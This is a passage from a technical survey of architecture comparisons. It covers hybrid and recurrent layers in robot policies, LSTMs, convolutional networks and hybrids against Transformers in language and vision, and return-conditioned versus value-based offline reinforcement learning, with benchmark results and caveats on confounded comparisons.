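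### Hybrid layers pass from the language model to the robot

Developers who start from a language model's weights also inherit its architecture. Qwen3.5 is a hybrid of linear and softmax attention, and so are the VLAs built on it. *Qwen-VLA* describes its backbone as mostly linear attention, with softmax attention at regular intervals. By the strict definition, the robot policy is therefore not a Transformer, although its action expert is.

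How much the change affects the action expert depends on how the expert is connected to the backbone. In τ0-VLA, the action tokens and the backbone's tokens attend to one another only at the full-attention layers, because the recurrent layers don't store separate keys and values for each token. In Qwen3.5's layout, only one layer in four uses full attention, so the action expert can exchange information with the backbone only at those layers. The expert in Qwen-RobotManip reads only the backbone's final output, so it would work the same way with any mixture of layers in the backbone.

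Robots have little need for the savings that hybrids offer on long inputs, since a robot with two cameras may supply fewer than 600 tokens. The Qwen Team says it chose Qwen3.5 mainly for its visual perception and ability to follow instructions, though it also mentions efficient encoding of long sequences. The recurrent layers came with Qwen3.5's weights. This is direct evidence that reuse can spread a design from one field to another without anyone showing that it suits the new field better.

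### Replacing the action expert with a recurrent network

*MambaAct* (Pham, Le and colleagues, 2026) made the opposite change. It kept the attention-based backbone of π0.5 and replaced the action expert with Mamba, a recurrent design whose gates depend on the current token. The aim was to increase speed, because the ten passes through the action expert took 70% of the time π0.5 needed to plan a movement.

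The new expert has 29.7 million parameters, compared with 311.5 million in the original. A small module summarizes the backbone's tokens in a single vector, which the expert uses instead of attending to each token. The vector adjusts every layer of the expert through FiLM, the method used in RT-1. The program computes it once and reuses it in all ten passes.

The researchers fine-tuned both versions three times, with different random seeds, on LIBERO, a set of simulated object-handling tasks. Each trained policy made 2,000 attempts. Average success rose from 96.72% to 97.80%, or about 22 more successes per 2,000 attempts. The time for the ten passes fell by 64.8%, from 160 to 56 milliseconds. The total time per plan fell by a smaller share, 53%, because the backbone still had to run.

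The Mamba expert also did well outside LIBERO. On LIBERO-Plus, which changes the lighting, camera position and other conditions, it succeeded in 79.7% of tasks, compared with 78.7% for the original. It did better than the original when the robot started in an unusual pose, but worse when the images were noisy. On a real arm, both versions had perfect scores with objects in familiar positions. With objects in unfamiliar positions, the Mamba expert scored 95.2% at pouring nuts, compared with the original's 86.5%, and 82.7% at placing tubes, compared with 76.9%. Each of these scores comes from 52 trials, so the differences are three to five trials.

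The most informative comparison involved Transformers as small as the Mamba expert:

| Small action expert | How it receives the backbone's summary | Success on LIBERO | Time per plan |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Mamba | FiLM and gates | 98.4% | 108 ms |
| Transformer | FiLM and gates | 85.7% | 74 ms |
| Mamba | Attention | 96.7% | 120 ms |
| Transformer | Attention | 75.6% | 86 ms |

The small Transformers were faster than the Mamba experts, so the speed-up over π0.5 came from the smaller size, and recurrence itself added some time. This is unsurprising, because the expert handled only ten action tokens at once in these tests, and attention over ten tokens needs just 100 scores per head. Mamba's advantage was staying accurate at this size. Pham and colleagues suggest that a recurrent network suits movements because each action depends closely on the one before it.

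That explanation is still a hypothesis. The comparison used one random seed, and every small expert started from random weights and trained for the same 30,000 steps. A small Transformer might need more training or different settings. The full-sized Transformer, which started from pretrained weights, did not have this problem. Still, the 13-point gap under identical conditions is large. The replacement also worked in SmolVLA, another robot model, where success rose from 81.3% to 85.0% and planning time halved.

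Developers can also speed up π0.5 without giving up the Transformer. SnapFlow keeps the architecture and trains the model further to generate a movement in one step instead of ten. Its developers reported 98.8% success on LIBERO, though they made only ten attempts per task, a fifth as many as Pham and colleagues. They also reported a 3.3-fold speed-up, compared with 2.1-fold for MambaAct. Together, these results show that a robot's action expert need not be a Transformer, but not that Transformers are a poor choice for it.

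### Does a better vision-language model make a better robot policy?

If robots benefit from what a VLM has learned, a more capable VLM should make a more capable robot. A clean test would change only the VLM and keep the action expert, robot data and training schedule fixed. Each comparison described here also changes something else.

Ma and colleagues attached an action expert to Qwen3-VL-2B, a general VLM with no earlier training on robot data. The resulting policy averaged 96.7% on LIBERO, the same as Pham and colleagues measured for π0.5, which had extensive robot training. On the harder LIBERO-Plus, the Qwen-based policy scored 71.8% and π0.5 scored 78.7%. That gap might be due to the VLM, the robot data or differences in the two groups' training procedures.

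High scores on familiar tasks can hide large weaknesses. OpenVLA's success rate was 76.6% on LIBERO but only 15.6% on LIBERO-Plus. The *Qwen-RobotManip Technical Report* makes the same criticism of standard benchmarks, on which models without large-scale robot training match or beat models with it. It therefore tests mainly under changed conditions and on unfamiliar robots. A study that swapped VLMs and measured only LIBERO would probably find little difference, even if the choice of VLM mattered.

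Results on real robots have other problems. When given the whole instruction at once, the low-level policy of τ0-VLA completed 11 of 40 trials on four long household tasks, and π0.5 completed 9. τ0-VLA has a newer backbone, but that may not explain the difference, because it was also trained on almost 22,000 hours of recordings from the model of robot used in the test. A difference of two trials could also easily be chance.

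Some evidence suggests that robots use only part of what a VLM can do. Pham and colleagues ran only the first 12 of the backbone's 18 layers and trained the Mamba expert on this shortened backbone. Success on LIBERO fell from 98.4% to 97.5%. In the real-world tests with unfamiliar positions, success fell by about three points for pouring and rose by about two for placing tubes. Picking up a known object may not require the later layers, although tasks with harder instructions might.

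The kind of training a backbone receives may matter more than its general ability. *Hy-Embodied-0.5-VLA* reports that a backbone trained on material about physical tasks learned robot control faster than general-purpose VLMs, though this is a company's account of its own system and concerns training data, not architecture. In a better-controlled test, Ma and colleagues kept Qwen3-VL-2B and added a parallel network that predicts features of upcoming camera images for the action expert to attend to. Success on LIBERO-Plus rose from 71.8% to 76.2%. They argue that VLMs lack knowledge of how scenes change because they learn from still images and captions. If so, a model could get better at describing pictures without becoming a much better basis for a robot.

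### Where the shared design stops

VLAs react slowly. In real-robot tests by Pham and colleagues, π0.5 needed about an eighth of a second to plan a movement. The robot then carried out 30 commands at 30 per second before planning again, so it moved for one second based on a single observation. This is fast enough for placing a tube in a holder, but a robot that trips has to react much sooner.

Faster controllers usually handle such reactions. Google DeepMind recommends combining its on-device VLA with low-level controllers for balance, force and collision-free movement. According to the model card, the VLA is also limited in controlling robots with many joints. Walking controllers are often still small feed-forward networks, since the job involves neither images nor words. A network with 50 inputs, two inner layers of 256 units and 20 outputs has about 83,000 weights, and can run hundreds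 of times per second on a modest processor. π0.5 has 3.62 billion parameters, roughly 43,000 times as many. With so few inputs and no long sequence to search, attention would add computation to a walking controller for little benefit.

The boundary between the VLA and the faster controller beneath it may be moving. Google's earlier robot models controlled only a humanoid's upper body. Parada reports that Gemini Robotics 2 can make the humanoid Apollo 2 walk to a table, pick up a watering can and carry it to a shelf. According to Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics 2.5*, the newer model also shifts the robot's centre of gravity as it steps, squats and bends. Neither source states whether the VLA drives the leg motors itself or sets targets for that controller.

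## Controlled comparisons in language and vision

To test whether the Transformer spread because it performs better, researchers train competing architectures on the same data with the same amount of computation. In these tests, the Transformer clearly outperforms the recurrent networks it replaced in language, but has little or no lead over convolutional networks in vision. Language models that use full attention in only a quarter of their layers, or fewer, often outperform models that use it in every layer.

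### Compute-equivalent gain

Researchers count training computation in FLOPs, which are single additions or multiplications. Compute-equivalent gain is how many times less computation one method needs to match another's performance. If a newer method reaches the same score as an older one with a tenth of the FLOPs, the gain is 10.

For language models, the score is usually the loss, the average of −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. Lower is better. As computation grows, the loss tends to follow a power law:

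L(C) = E + A / Cᵃ

E is the part of the loss that no model can remove, because text is never fully predictable. The rest is the reducible loss. If two methods have the same exponent a and differ only in A, the better one reduces compute by a constant factor, so a method that halves the compute needed for a small model also halves it for a large one. If the newer method has a larger exponent b, that factor grows in proportion to C raised to the power 1 − a/b, so a modest lead in a small test becomes a large one at scale.

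### LSTMs against Transformers

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, measured how much the Transformer improves on the LSTM (long short-term memory), a recurrent network widely used for language before 2017. They trained single-layer LSTMs, modern Transformers (with pre-normalization, rotary position embeddings and gated feed-forward layers) and old-style Transformers without these refinements, all on the same web text. The Transformers had 1.6 to 29 million parameters and the LSTMs 1.6 to 20.5 million. The researchers tuned the learning rate separately for each kind of model across a range of sizes.

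To reach a loss of 5.3, the LSTM needed 7.9 times as much computation as the modern Transformer. To reach 4.4, it needed 29 times as much. The fitted exponents explain why the gap grew:

| Model | Exponent | Extra computation to halve the reducible loss |
|---|---:|---:|
| LSTM | 0.067 | about 31,000-fold |
| Old-style Transformer | 0.089 | about 2,400-fold |
| Modern Transformer | 0.093 | about 1,700-fold |

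With these exponents, the gain nearly doubles each time the LSTM's computation grows tenfold. The refinements since 2017 barely changed the exponent, and most of those tested reduced the computation needed by less than a factor of two. Switching from the LSTM to the Transformer is projected to reduce it far more, by a factor of 352 at the computing budgets of notable models in 2023, even for an old-style Transformer whose developers divided their computation poorly between parameters and data.

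That projection goes far beyond the measurements and is sensitive to small errors. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that all the changes they considered, from the LSTM onward, together produced a 3,360-fold gain by 2023. If the difference between the exponents were 25% smaller or larger, the estimate would range from 485-fold to about 36,000-fold.

The experiments were also small, with the largest Transformer tested about 1/240 the size of a language model with 7 billion parameters. Each model received only 128 tokens at a time, so the results are weak evidence about long texts, and the LSTM's training signal reached back through at most 32 of those tokens. Using a single LSTM layer was reasonable because a second made the results worse at every size, though larger LSTMs might benefit from more layers. Researchers have spent years learning how to scale Transformers but have published little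 on scaling LSTMs. Gundlach and colleagues accept that better settings could narrow the gap or even change the exponent.

The comparison also changes several things, since the LSTM lacks the Transformer's deep residual stack and separate feed-forward layers as well as its attention. The result favours the Transformer as a whole but doesn't show how much attention contributes. A sharper test would keep the stack and change only how the layers mix information across tokens.

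### Convolutional networks against Vision Transformers

Comparisons in vision come closer to such a test, because modern convolutional networks also have residual connections. The early evidence favoured attention. Dosovitskiy and colleagues trained six Vision Transformers and seven ResNets, an older convolutional design, on the same 300 million labelled pictures. The Vision Transformers matched the ResNets' average accuracy across five datasets with a quarter to a half of the computation.

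Better convolutional networks closed much of this gap. *A ConvNet for the 2020s* (2022), the paper that introduced ConvNeXt, reports that it matched or beat Swin Transformers, a kind of vision transformer, of similar size after both had trained on a large set of labelled images. Smith, Brock and colleagues (2023), in *ConvNets Match Vision Transformers at Scale*, then tested a common belief that convolutional networks fall behind when the dataset is as large as the web. They trained NFNets, a purely convolutional family, on about 4 billion labelled images, fine-tuned them on ImageNet, and compared the best one with published Vision Transformers:

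| Network | Training time on TPU-v4 chips, in core hours | ImageNet accuracy |
|---|---:|---:|
| NFNet-F7+ (convolutional) | 110,000 | 90.4% |
| ViT-g/14 | 120,000 | 90.2% |
| SoViT-400m/14 | 130,000 | 90.3% |
| ViT-G/14 | 280,000 | 90.45% |

The match is close but not fully controlled. Smith and colleagues trained only the convolutional networks. They took the Vision Transformers' accuracies from other papers, which had trained the models on a slightly smaller version of the dataset, and estimated how much time that training would have taken on the same chips. NFNets were also optimized for those chips and run less well on others. The results suggest that attention gives no large advantage in classifying labelled images, but they do not show that the two designs are exactly equal.

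Vision-language models need more from an image encoder than a category label. *ViTamin* (Chen, Yu and colleagues, 2024) therefore compared encoders by training each one with CLIP's contrastive method on the same captioned images. It scored each encoder on ImageNet without training it on ImageNet's labels. The networks had similar numbers of parameters but did not use exactly the same amount of computation.

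Here the Vision Transformer had a small lead over ConvNeXt that grew with model size. After 1.28 billion training examples, a Vision Transformer with about 85 million parameters and 16-pixel patches was only 0.3 percentage points ahead of a ConvNeXt of similar size. Increasing both models to about 300 million parameters added 6.3 points for the Vision Transformer and 4.9 for ConvNeXt. However, ConvNeXt beat Vision Transformers that used larger, 32-pixel patches. Chen, Yu and colleagues suggest that finer detail helps because captions describe more of a picture than a category label does.

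The best results came from networks that combine convolution and attention, such as the one described in *CoAtNet* (2021). In the contrastive tests, a mid-sized CoAtNet beat the Vision Transformer by 2.9 points and ConvNeXt by 3.2. CoAtNet gained less from growing larger, but the largest version used so much memory that the researchers had to halve its training batch, so that comparison is uneven. The same researchers then built ViTamin, which has a few convolutional layers followed by a Transformer. Its large version beat a Vision Transformer of similar size by 2.0 points with the same data and training procedure.

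Convolution also remains competitive outside classification. In *nnU-Net Revisited* (Isensee, Wald and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark of methods for outlining organs and tumours in 3D medical scans, well-configured convolutional networks did better than designs based on Transformers or Mamba. Isensee and colleagues blame earlier claims to the contrary on poor validation and a bias towards novel architectures.

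For image generation, *DiC* (2025) compares a convolutional generator with DiT, the original Diffusion Transformer, at similar computation. The convolutional model scored 13.11 and the Transformer 20.05 on FID, which compares the statistics of generated and real images and is better when lower. *Attentive Convolution* (2025) replaced only the attention operation in an existing image generator with a form of convolution, and reports better quality and efficiency. A possible reason is that attention in several trained image generators falls mostly on nearby patches, as *DiCo* (2025) found, and a convolution can combine these with less computation. Each paper introduces its own design, so the developers had more reason to tune the new network than the old one.

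Vision-language models use Vision Transformers almost exclusively, and attention's small and uneven lead in vision does not explain why. Smith and colleagues mention that a Transformer has the practical advantage of letting developers use similar components for images and text.

### Replacing most of the attention layers

Modern recurrent layers fit into the same stack as attention layers, so language researchers can swap one for the other and leave the feed-forward layers in place. In *Hybrid Architectures for Language Models*, Bae, Acun and colleagues (2026) did this at Meta with models of about one billion parameters, comparing two ways of mixing attention with the recurrent design Mamba. An inter-layer hybrid alternates whole attention layers with whole Mamba layers. An intra-layer hybrid has some layers in which half the heads use attention and the other half use Mamba.

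The Transformer trained on 60 billion tokens. The other designs use less computation per token, so the same budget of 4.5 × 10²⁰ FLOPs paid for 71 to 73 billion:

| Model | Layers with full attention | Loss, same data | Loss, same computation | Accuracy, same computation | Cache at 8,000 tokens |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Transformer | 16 of 16 | 2.750 | 2.750 | 52.0% | 256 MiB |
| Full and windowed attention | 3 of 16 | 2.741 | 2.724 | 53.8% | 63 MiB |
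| Mamba | 0 of 13 | 2.758 | 2.736 | 53.5% | 13 MiB |
| Inter-layer hybrid | 2 of 13 | 2.735 | 2.716 | 54.0% | 43 MiB |
| Intra-layer hybrid | 2 of 13, half the heads | 2.728 | 2.709 | 54.9% | 38 MiB |

Accuracy is the average over several standard tests, with a few worked examples in each prompt. The Transformer had the worst loss and accuracy at equal computation. The intra-layer hybrid's 0.041 lead in loss means it gave the correct next token about 4% more probability on average.

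The model with windowed attention is a control because it has no recurrence. At equal computation, it achieved about three quarters of the inter-layer hybrid's improvement over the Transformer. Most of that improvement therefore came from using layers that need less computation, and a smaller part from making those layers recurrent.

Attention appears to help with tasks that require finding information, even though pure Mamba reached a lower loss than the Transformer at equal computation. Bae and colleagues fine-tuned the models to summarize long government reports and to answer trivia questions from TriviaQA. Mamba scored 13.1 on the reports and 36.5 on TriviaQA, while the Transformer scored 20.6 and 51.9. The inter-layer hybrid, with just two attention layers, scored 19.6 and 51.7.

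Hybrids also did well at retrieving a seven-digit number hidden in a long text. They still found it in texts up to about one and a half times as long as those in training, while the Transformer's accuracy dropped to nearly zero at those lengths. Hybrids worked best with attention in the middle layers, and putting it in the first layer made them worse than either pure design.

### How much attention to keep

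In *A Systematic Analysis of Hybrid Linear Attention*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2025) studied the proportion of attention layers more broadly. They trained 72 models, half with 340 million parameters and half with 1.3 billion, using six kinds of recurrent layer. For each kind, they trained a purely recurrent model and hybrids with 24, 12, 6 or 3 recurrent layers per attention layer.

Scores on ordinary language tests hardly changed with the ratio. At 1.3 billion parameters, most models averaged between 0.55 and 0.57, and the Transformer averaged 0.548. But moving from a ratio of 24:1 to 3:1 nearly doubled the recall score on RULER, a set of tests that require finding and combining information in long inputs. Purely recurrent models scored roughly 0.1 to 0.35 on RULER and the Transformer about 0.42, while most hybrids at 3:1 approached or passed the Transformer. Choosing the ratio by loss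 alone would therefore probably leave a model with too little attention.

Wang and colleagues recommend three to six recurrent layers for each attention layer, which cuts the key-value cache to between a quarter and a seventh of its size in a model with only attention layers. The choice of recurrent layer also matters. RetNet, whose memory fades at a fixed rate whatever the input, had almost no recall even with attention layers added. The best recurrent layer on its own did not always make the best hybrid. Gated DeltaNet led among the purely recurrent models, but at 340 million parameters a hybrid built on HGRN-2 outperformed one built on Gated DeltaNet.

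These models trained on inputs of at most 4,096 tokens, and the experiments included no ratio between 3:1 and full attention. Bae and colleagues did test an equal mix, which gave the lowest loss of any ratio, 2.725 compared with 2.735 at about 5:1. They still recommend about 5:1 because an equal mix gives up much of the gain in speed. *Linear Attention Architectures*, a comparison of newer recurrent layers at 350 million parameters, likewise found that hybrids generally had lower loss than purely recurrent stacks but trained more slowly. Changing the optimizer, the rule that updates the parameters during training, also consistently lowered the loss in those experiments, so a comparison can mislead if it tunes the training method for only one architecture.

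### Olmo Hybrid against Olmo 3

The largest of these tests comes from the Allen Institute for AI. In *Olmo Hybrid*, Merrill, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a hybrid with 7 billion parameters on about 6 trillion tokens to compare with the institute's earlier Olmo 3. Three of every four layers use Gated DeltaNet, and the fourth uses full attention.

Olmo Hybrid reached the same loss on web text as Olmo 3 with 35% fewer tokens, a compute-equivalent gain of about 1.5. It reached the same score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic and professional knowledge, with 49% fewer tokens, a gain of about 2. Both models use full attention in the same share of layers. The remaining layers are recurrent in Olmo Hybrid and use windowed attention in Olmo 3, so the results show how recurrence compares with windowed attention, not what happens when full attention is removed.

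The later results are less tightly matched. After the main training, the hybrid was ahead of Olmo 3 in mathematics but behind in code. Further training on selected data put it ahead in every group of standard tests, but this stage used a different data mixture and a larger batch than Olmo 3's. On RULER with 64,000 tokens, the hybrid scored 76.9 and Olmo 3 scored 70.9 when both used the same context-extension method. At 4,000 tokens, Olmo 3 was ahead, 95.8 to 92.8.

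Merrill and colleagues also ran a smaller study in which only the architecture changed. They trained each design at seven sizes, from 60 million to 1 billion parameters, and measured the loss at five amounts of data. They fitted a power law with separate terms for N parameters and D tokens:

L(N, D) = E + A / Nᵃ + B / Dᵇ

The exponents for the Transformer and the hybrid did not detectably differ. With both exponents fixed at 0.22, the data term's coefficient, B, was 94.9 for the Transformer and 83.7 for the hybrid. The Transformer would therefore need about 1.8 times as many tokens as the hybrid to make the data term equally small. This resembles a constant-factor improvement, unlike the widening gap between the LSTM and the Transformer.

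The study's results are less certain for large models. When all its terms are free to vary, the fitted law projects that the hybrid's loss will be 0.042 lower at 10²² FLOPs. But the 95% interval runs from 0.14 lower to 0.06 higher, so the hybrid may have no advantage at that scale.

### What the attention layers contribute

The same study included models with no attention. At about one billion parameters, Merrill and colleagues averaged the loss on mathematics, code and general questions, measured in bits per byte of text:

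| Model | Bits per byte (lower is better) |
|---|---:|
| Gated DeltaNet with attention, 3:1 | 0.669 |
| Gated DeltaNet only | 0.677 |
| Transformer | 0.682 |
| Mamba-2 with attention, 3:1 | 0.698 |
| Mamba-2 only | 0.72 |

Adding some attention helped both recurrent designs, but the choice of recurrent layer made a bigger difference. The Mamba-2 hybrid did worse than the Transformer here, while the hybrids in Meta's tests, also built with Mamba-2, did better. The two groups used different Transformer baselines, amounts of data and layer arrangements, any of which could explain the different results. Hybrids vary too much for the category as a whole to be reliably better or worse than Transformers.

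The model with only Gated DeltaNet slightly beat the Transformer, so a lack of attention alone cannot explain why the LSTM fell so far behind. Each Gated DeltaNet head stores a matrix, where an LSTM layer stores a vector, and the models keep the Transformer's residual stack and feed-forward layers. Much of the Transformer's advantage over the LSTM may come from this surrounding structure.

Attention helps more with some kinds of token than others. *Comparing Transformers and Hybrid Models at the Token Level* (Li and Merrill, 2026) compares the losses of Olmo 3 and Olmo Hybrid at every position in the same text. On average, the hybrid gave about 3.9% more probability than Olmo 3 to nouns, main verbs and other content words, and about 2.4% more to function words such as "the" and "of". Its advantage almost disappeared on long repeated phrases. In constructed tests, the hybrid was better at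 tracking which person had which role, while Olmo 3 was better at closing brackets opened earlier. A layer with full attention can look up the earlier phrase or bracket directly.

This matters for agents, which often have to reproduce file names, code and tool results from their records exactly. Average loss gives little weight to such tokens if most of the text doesn't require exact lookup. It also doesn't reveal problems that appear in later training. According to Interconnects' *Olmo Hybrid and future LLM architectures*, the hybrid gained on knowledge tests but lost on extended reasoning when the Olmo team applied Olmo 3's instruction and reasoning training to it. The article's best guess is that the training examples, many of them written by stronger models, suited the new architecture less well. Immature software also cancelled the expected savings in reinforcement learning, which took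 more computation for the hybrid than for Olmo 3.

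## Controlled comparisons in offline reinforcement learning

Researchers in language and vision could swap one network for another while keeping the training task the same. Offline reinforcement learning, which trains agents only on recorded behaviour, has fewer such comparisons because researchers introduced the Transformer there along with a new training objective. Much of the success they first credited to the network came from the objective or the choice of recordings.

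### Asking for a high return

Feeding the desired return into the policy is an older idea than the Decision Transformer. *Transformers in Reinforcement Learning* (Agarwal, Abdul Rahman and colleagues, 2023) describes a forerunner, upside-down reinforcement learning, in which a network predicts an action from the current state, a desired return and the time remaining. The Decision Transformer (Chen and colleagues, 2021) gave a similar task to a GPT-style Transformer and added the recent history to its input.

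The Decision Transformer learns to predict each recorded action from the history so far and the return-to-go, which is the sum of the rewards still to come. When the actions are joystick moves, the training error is −ln p, as in a language model, where p is the probability the model gave to the recorded move. For continuous motor commands, the error is the squared difference between the predicted and recorded commands. Chen and colleagues found no benefit in also predicting the states and returns.

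During training, the return-to-go is the total reward the agent went on to collect in the rest of the episode. When the agent acts, that total is not yet known, so the operator supplies a target instead. Suppose an agent has wandered at random through a small network of paths, losing 1 point per step until it reached a goal. From one junction, some walks took two steps and others took six, so their returns-to-go were −2 and −6. Given a target of −2, the policy takes the turning that began the short walks. After that step, the remaining target is −1. Chen and colleagues showed on a similar task that the policy can find short routes without learning from expert recordings.

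### Planning by search and learning values

Janner, Li and Levine independently developed the Trajectory Transformer in *Offline Reinforcement Learning as One Big Sequence Modeling Problem* (2021). It predicts whole recordings, including states and rewards, and rounds each number into a bin to make a separate token. A robot with 17 sensor readings and 6 motors therefore needs 24 tokens per step, counting the reward, or 25 with the return-to-go, while the Decision Transformer needs three. According to *A Survey on Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2022), the Trajectory Transformer is trained to predict every token, while the Decision Transformer is trained to predict only the actions.

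The Trajectory Transformer uses its predictions of what happens next to plan. It does so with beam search, a method that language systems use to find likely sentences, which extends several candidate sequences at once and repeatedly discards the weaker ones. Language systems keep the most probable sequences, whereas the Trajectory Transformer generates probable steps but keeps the sequences with the highest sum of predicted rewards so far and predicted return-to-go. The agent carries out the first action of the best sequence, then plans again. Because the candidates come from the model, they stay close to behaviour in the recordings, where its predictions are more reliable.

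Value-based methods such as conservative Q-learning (CQL) estimate the total future reward of each action and choose the action with the highest estimate. They learn by moving each estimate towards the reward received plus the estimated value of the next state. CQL also lowers its estimates for actions missing from the recorded data, because these estimates would otherwise tend to be too high.

### When the high return was luck

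Suppose action A pays 10 with probability 0.1 and otherwise nothing, while action B always pays 5. The recordings contain both equally often. Every episode with a return of 10 used A, so a policy conditioned on a return of 10 always picks A and earns 1 on average, whereas B would earn 5. More recordings would not help, because the policy has already learned correctly that only A produces a return of 10.

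Brandfonbrener, Bietti and colleagues (2022), in *When does return-conditioned supervised learning work for offline reinforcement learning?*, give a formula for the policy that unlimited data would produce:

π(a | s, g) = β(a | s) · P(g | s, a) / P(g | s)

Here β is the policy that made the recordings, and P(g | s, a) is how often action a in state s led to the return g. For action A, the formula gives 0.5 × 0.1 / 0.05 = 1. The formula includes how often an action produced the requested return but does not include the action's other outcomes. A value-based method averages all of A's outcomes and selects B.

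Conditioning on a return of 5 would fix this example, but in some problems no target return produces the best policy. Suppose a good action gives a return of 1 with probability 0.9, a bad action gives 1 with probability 0.1, and both otherwise give 0. If the recorded policy chose the good action only 10% of the time, the two actions account for equally many successes, since 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.9 × 0.1. A policy conditioned on a return of 1 therefore picks each action half the time and averages 0.5, while always choosing the good action would average 0.9. Conditioning on a return of 0 makes it choose the bad action almost always.

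*You Can't Count on Luck* (Paster, McIlraith and Ba, 2022) makes the same argument about luck, and Brandfonbrener and colleagues credit two other groups with raising it at about the same time. Paster and colleagues tested it in games involving chance, where the best possible average score was 1. In a gambling task, the return-conditioned policy scored −0.02 and CQL scored 1.0. In Connect Four against an unpredictable opponent, the return-conditioned policy scored 0.80 and CQL scored 0.61, so chance does not always favour value-based methods. The usual benchmarks, Atari games and simulated walking robots, involve almost no chance, so the problem does not show up in them.

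Paster and colleagues' remedy, ESPER, sorts the recordings into groups that do not depend on lucky events, and replaces each return with its group's average. It scored 1.0 at gambling and 0.99 at Connect Four. ESPER did well even with a simple feed-forward network, which suggests that the problem was the objective rather than the Transformer. *ACT* (2023) replaces the return-to-go with the advantage, which is how much better an action is than the policy's average behaviour in the same state.

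Return conditioning can also fail when the environment has no randomness, because it relies on whole episodes that went well. If the recorded policy chose correctly one time in ten at each of ten steps, only one episode in ten billion would be correct throughout. A value-based method only needs each good step to appear somewhere in the recordings, because it can join the beginning of one episode to the end of another, which researchers call stitching.

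Brandfonbrener and colleagues prove a bound that covers both luck and rare returns. With unlimited data and rewards between 0 and 1, the policy's average return over H steps falls short of the requested return by at most

ε (1/α + 2) H²

where ε is the largest chance that a step departs from its usual outcome, and α is the share of recorded episodes that achieved the requested return. Without chance, ε is 0 and the policy achieves the return it is asked for, provided that some recordings did. With limited data, however, a rare return is hard to learn. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) still lists these conditions as fundamental limits that value-based methods do not share.

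### Results against value-based methods

Chen and colleagues tested the Decision Transformer on D4RL, a collection of recorded behaviour with scores scaled so that a random policy gets 0 and an expert gets 100. Over nine datasets from simulated walking and running robots, it averaged 74.7, while CQL averaged 63.9. On four Atari games, trained on 1% of a large set of recorded play, it beat CQL at Breakout and Seaquest and came close at Pong. At Qbert it scored 15.4, while CQL scored 104.2.

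The lead on D4RL did not last. Chen and colleagues had copied CQL's scores from its original paper. When Emmons, Eysenbach and colleagues (2021) reran CQL for *RvS* on a corrected version of the recordings, it averaged 80.6 over the same nine datasets.

Bhargava, Chitnis and colleagues (2023), in *When Should We Prefer Decision Transformers for Offline Reinforcement Learning?*, compared the methods more systematically. They also used Robomimic, a benchmark of simulated robot-arm tasks, where the score is the percentage of successful attempts. To make rewards sparse on D4RL, they moved each episode's total reward to its last step:

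| Recordings | Rewards | Decision Transformer | CQL | Behaviour cloning |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| D4RL, nine datasets | Dense | 77.5 | 83.6 | 38.7 |
| D4RL, nine datasets | Sparse | 76.6 | 40.8 | 38.7 |
| Robomimic, made by partly trained policies | Dense | 89.6 | 35.2 | 57.2 |
| Robomimic, made by partly trained policies | Sparse | 88.2 | 30.0 | 57.2 |
| Robomimic, made by a skilled person | Sparse | 83.1 | 45.6 | 91.3 |

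Moving the rewards to the end of each D4RL recording halved CQL's score, even though the states and actions stayed the same. CQL has to pass information about a late reward back through its estimates one step at a time, while the Decision Transformer receives the total reward at every step. Plain behaviour cloning did best on skilled human demonstrations, where almost everything is worth copying.

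CQL did better than the Decision Transformer on tasks that require stitching, scoring 49.6 to 27.9 in a simulated maze with dense rewards. It also lost the least performance when Bhargava and colleagues trained the policies on lower-quality recordings and then added strong random noise to the policies' actions.

In a task called Key-to-Door, the agent passes through three rooms and earns a reward at a door in the last one only if it picked up a key in the first. After training on 10,000 random episodes, the Decision Transformer succeeded in 94.6% of attempts and CQL in 13.3%. Behaviour cloning on only the successful episodes reached 95.1%, so knowing how each episode ended was enough to learn the task, without a target return as input. The Decision Transformer's lead over CQL therefore does not by itself show the value of attention over long periods.

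### Copying only the better recordings

Filtered behaviour cloning, a simpler method than the Decision Transformer, ranks recordings by return, discards all but the best, and trains a policy to copy those. In the original Decision Transformer paper, Chen and colleagues report an average score across eight D4RL datasets of 56.7 for copying the best 10% and 56.1 for the Decision Transformer.

They objected that finding the right percentage requires trying the policies in the environment. Choosing a target return has the same problem. Emmons and colleagues tuned the target for each task. In one walking task, their return-conditioned feed-forward network achieved a return of about 70 with a target of 100, and about 105 with a target of 110.

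Omori, Dong and Ross (2025), in *Should We Ever Prefer Decision Transformer for Offline Reinforcement Learning?*, compared filtered cloning with the Decision Transformer on the sparse-reward tasks where the latter had looked best. They trained a small feed-forward network to imitate only the top 10% of recordings on D4RL and only the successful ones on Robomimic. Filtered cloning averaged 78.2 on D4RL, compared with 75.4 for the Decision Transformer, and did better on seven of the nine datasets. On Robomimic it succeeded in 89% of attempts, compared with 86%. These leads are small relative to the variation between training runs, but the feed-forward network had half as many parameters and trained in about a third of the time.

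Filtering works less well when recordings are scarce. On the small Atari datasets, Chen and colleagues' policy that copied the best 10% of the data scored 28.5 at Breakout, while the Decision Transformer scored 267.5. Filtering discards poor play, which still contains information about how a game works.

### The network, the objective and the data

The original comparison with CQL changed the network and the objective together, and filtered cloning with a feed-forward network also changes the data. Other tests come closer to changing one thing at a time:

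| What changes | From | To | Test | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---:|
| Network and history | Decision Transformer | Feed-forward network with a target return | D4RL, 12 datasets | 57.0 → 54.7 |
| Network | Transformer, plain cloning | Feed-forward network, plain cloning | Robomimic can task, sparse | 48.7 → 64.7 |
| Network and target return | Decision Transformer, best 10% of recordings | Feed-forward network, best 10% | D4RL, sparse | 72.9 → 78.2 |
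| Objective | Transformer, plain cloning | Transformer with a target return | Robomimic can task, sparse | 48.7 → 92.8 |
| Objective | Feed-forward network with a target return | Feed-forward network with a target location | D4RL ant maze | 25.6 → 53.5 |
| Data | Decision Transformer, all recordings | Decision Transformer, best 10% | D4RL, sparse | 75.4 → 72.9 |

The first and fifth rows come from Emmons and colleagues, the second and fourth from Bhargava and colleagues, and the third and sixth from Omori and colleagues. The tests differ too much for an exact ranking, but the largest changes came from what the policy was told to aim for. In the ant maze, where a four-legged robot has to reach a given place, telling the policy the location, which a return does not contain, more than doubled the score. The Decision Transformer scored 19.8 there. Switching from a Transformer to a feed-forward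 network lowered the score by about two points in one test and raised it in the other two.

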